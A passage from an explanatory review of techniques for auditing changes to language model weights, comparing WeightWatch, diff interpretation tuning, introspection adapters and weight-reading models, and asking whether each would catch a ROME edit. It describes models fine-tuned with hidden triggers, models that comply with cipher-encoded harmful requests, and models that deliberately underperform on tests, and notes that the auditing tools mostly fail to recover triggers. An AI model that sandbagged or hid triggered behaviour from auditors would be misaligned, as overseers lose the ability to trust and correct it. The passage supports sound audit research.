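The method can also help describe a change when the investigator has no trigger to test. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through three public models, collected the conversations at the two ends of each direction's range, and had GPT-5.1 summarise what those conversations had in common. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the summaries of 26 directions mention emoji, compared with one for OLMo 7B and two for Llama 3.1 8B. A simple test confirmed that Qwen uses emoji more often. Given 50 prompts for which an emoji would be suitable, Qwen used one in 50 per cent of its replies, OLMo in 26 per cent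 and Llama in 6 per cent.

The absence of such a direction means much less. Political content made up between 1.7 and 3.7 per cent of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but none of the model's summaries mentioned it. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest the data may not have changed the model's behaviour. The method also can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the conversations, so it would miss most secret triggers.

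WeightWatch normally requires the original weights. When Zhong and Raghunathan applied it to the fine-tuned weights alone, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others.

### Training a model to describe its own change

*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (Goel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents diff interpretation tuning, a method for getting a description of the change from the altered model itself. The method trains one LoRA adapter for a given model. Anyone can then add it to a fine-tuned copy of that model and ask the copy what its fine-tuning changed.

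The training set consists of models $M_1, \dots, M_n$, all fine-tuned from the same original, each with a correct answer $y_i$ to a fixed question $q$. The fine-tuned weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only the adapter $A_D$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log P_{M_i \oplus A_D}\big[\,y_i \mid q\,\big],$$

where $M_i \oplus A_D$ is the $i$-th model with the adapter added. As with EditScope, the input is always the same, so the adapter can only get the answers right by making use of how the models differ.

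In the first experiment, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one LoRAs, each of which makes a model refer to a particular topic, such as basketball, when the user's message begins with a certain code. They trained the adapter on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100, always asking what topic the model had been trained on. In the second experiment, each LoRA was trained on 100 invented news stories based on one headline, and the adapter had to recover the headline, which never appeared in the stories. A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5.

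| Adapter trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden topics | Hidden topics | 4.76 | 4.82 |
| Headlines | Headlines | 4.22 | 4.56 |
| Hidden topics | Headlines | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| Headlines | Hidden topics | 1.22 | 1.16 |
| No adapter | Hidden topics | 1.21 | 1.12 |

The results in the first two rows are impressive. The adapter named the hidden topic without being given the code that triggers it, and it did nearly as well when the trigger was an invisible character. It also worked on LoRAs of higher rank than any in its training set. When training had changed all of a model's weights, the adapter still did well on Gemma3-4B and less well on Qwen3-4B.

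The next two rows show that an adapter trained on one kind of change does not work on another. Goel and colleagues attribute this to the small, uniform training sets.

Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the trigger, a three-digit code, instead of the topic. It failed on all 100 test cases for each of five models, while random guessing would have been right about one time in a thousand. They suggest this task may be harder in principle, because a model can produce a behaviour without being able to work out which input would set it off.

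With a trained change, an investigator can often find out what the model does but not when it does it. With a ROME edit, the difficulty is roughly reversed. The subject is the trigger that determines when the edit acts, and the formula makes it the easiest part to recover. The new answer takes more work to recover because the later layers have to decode it.

### Larger versions of the same idea

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained on a wider range of behaviours and mostly used a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They also added a training stage that rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. Model size mattered most. In a test on three Qwen3 models, the share of correct descriptions rose from 37.7 per cent for the model with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3 per cent for the one with 14 billion.

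In Shenoy and colleagues' comparison on AuditBench, an investigating program using the adapter found the hidden behaviour 59 per cent of the time, against 53 per cent with the next-best tool. But Sheshadri and colleagues' plain-text tool had scored 58.0 per cent overall in their own tests, so the adapter's lead may be only one percentage point. More convincing evidence for the adapter is that it produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models, none of which closely resembled its training set.

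The adapter had the same difficulty with triggers as the smaller adapters. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that comply with harmful requests written in a cipher. In seven of the nine, the adapter revealed that the model no longer refused such requests, but it never revealed the cipher. For a copy of the model with 52 reward-model errors, 16 of the behaviours came out with the adapter and 2 without it, but the aim that connects them never did.

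The adapter's descriptions can also be wrong. When Shenoy and colleagues used it to look for models that deliberately underperform on tests, it reported this behaviour in 33.0 per cent of its answers about two models that do this, and in 15.8 per cent of its answers about similar models that don't. A single report of deliberate underperformance is therefore weak evidence that a model does it.

Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026), in *WaXup*, found that the original method is fragile when the suspect model's training differs from that of the practice models, for instance in its learning rate. The adapter also soon memorises the practice models. To prevent this, they create extra practice models by taking a weighted average of two existing models' weights, $\lambda\theta_i + (1 - \lambda)\theta_j$, and combining their descriptions. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7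 percentage points. It also helped on a large set of ordinary language tasks, but the descriptions of those test tasks had appeared in training, so that experiment shows that the adapter can recognise known tasks in new weights, not that it can describe new ones.

Another approach gives the weights to a separate model as input, without running the suspect model. *LoRAcles* reports the best results so far on AuditBench and the first real success at describing triggers that depend on the meaning of a prompt. It also warns that these weight-reading models often hallucinate details and report only the most prominent changes. The model card for *LoRAcle*, a reader for a Qwen model with 30 billion weights, adds that it reliably recovers the topic of a fine-tune but can attach a fact to the wrong name. That error may be acceptable in a summary of a model's habits, but not when an investigator needs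 to know whether someone moved the Eiffel Tower or the Louvre to Rome.

### Which method to use, and whether it would find a ROME edit

| Method | Access needed | Output | Tested on ROME edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank truncation | Original and altered weights | Answers that lead to guesses, which need checking | No |
| WeightWatch | Original and altered weights, plus ordinary conversations | An alarm and the conversation that set it off | No |
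| Diff interpretation tuning | The altered model and an adapter trained on thousands of labelled copies of the original | A description, without the trigger | No |

The last column is based on the main published experiments, which all use trained changes or unlearning. How the methods would perform on a ROME edit has to be inferred from how they work.

Rank truncation would not change a single ROME edit, since the update already has rank one. It might help if the publisher had also lightly fine-tuned the model. If the edit is the largest component of the weight difference in its layer, keeping only that component would remove most of the changes from fine-tuning and leave a cleaner update for the formula.

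WeightWatch should respond to a ROME edit, because the edited matrix adds the value change $r_*$ whenever the subject appears, and $r_*$ is the direction the program would monitor. If the subject is as well known as the Eiffel Tower, some of the ordinary conversations would probably mention it, so its effect would already be part of the normal range and WeightWatch would raise no alarm. But those conversations should fall at one end of the range, where an investigator could read them and see that they are all about the tower. This could supply a subject missing from the candidate list. For a rank-one update, sorting the conversations by the size of $\Delta W\,k$, as when measuring an edit's reach, would work even better.

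An adapter trained on hidden topics would most likely fail on a ROME edit, because these adapters transfer badly even between two kinds of LoRA. Training one on ROME edits looks feasible, since each practice edit takes seconds to make and comes with a correct description. Such an adapter might identify the subject, relation and answer together, which EditScope doesn't do. It would have to match the right name to the right fact. The investigator could check its answer against the key in the update, which isn't possible for a change made by training.
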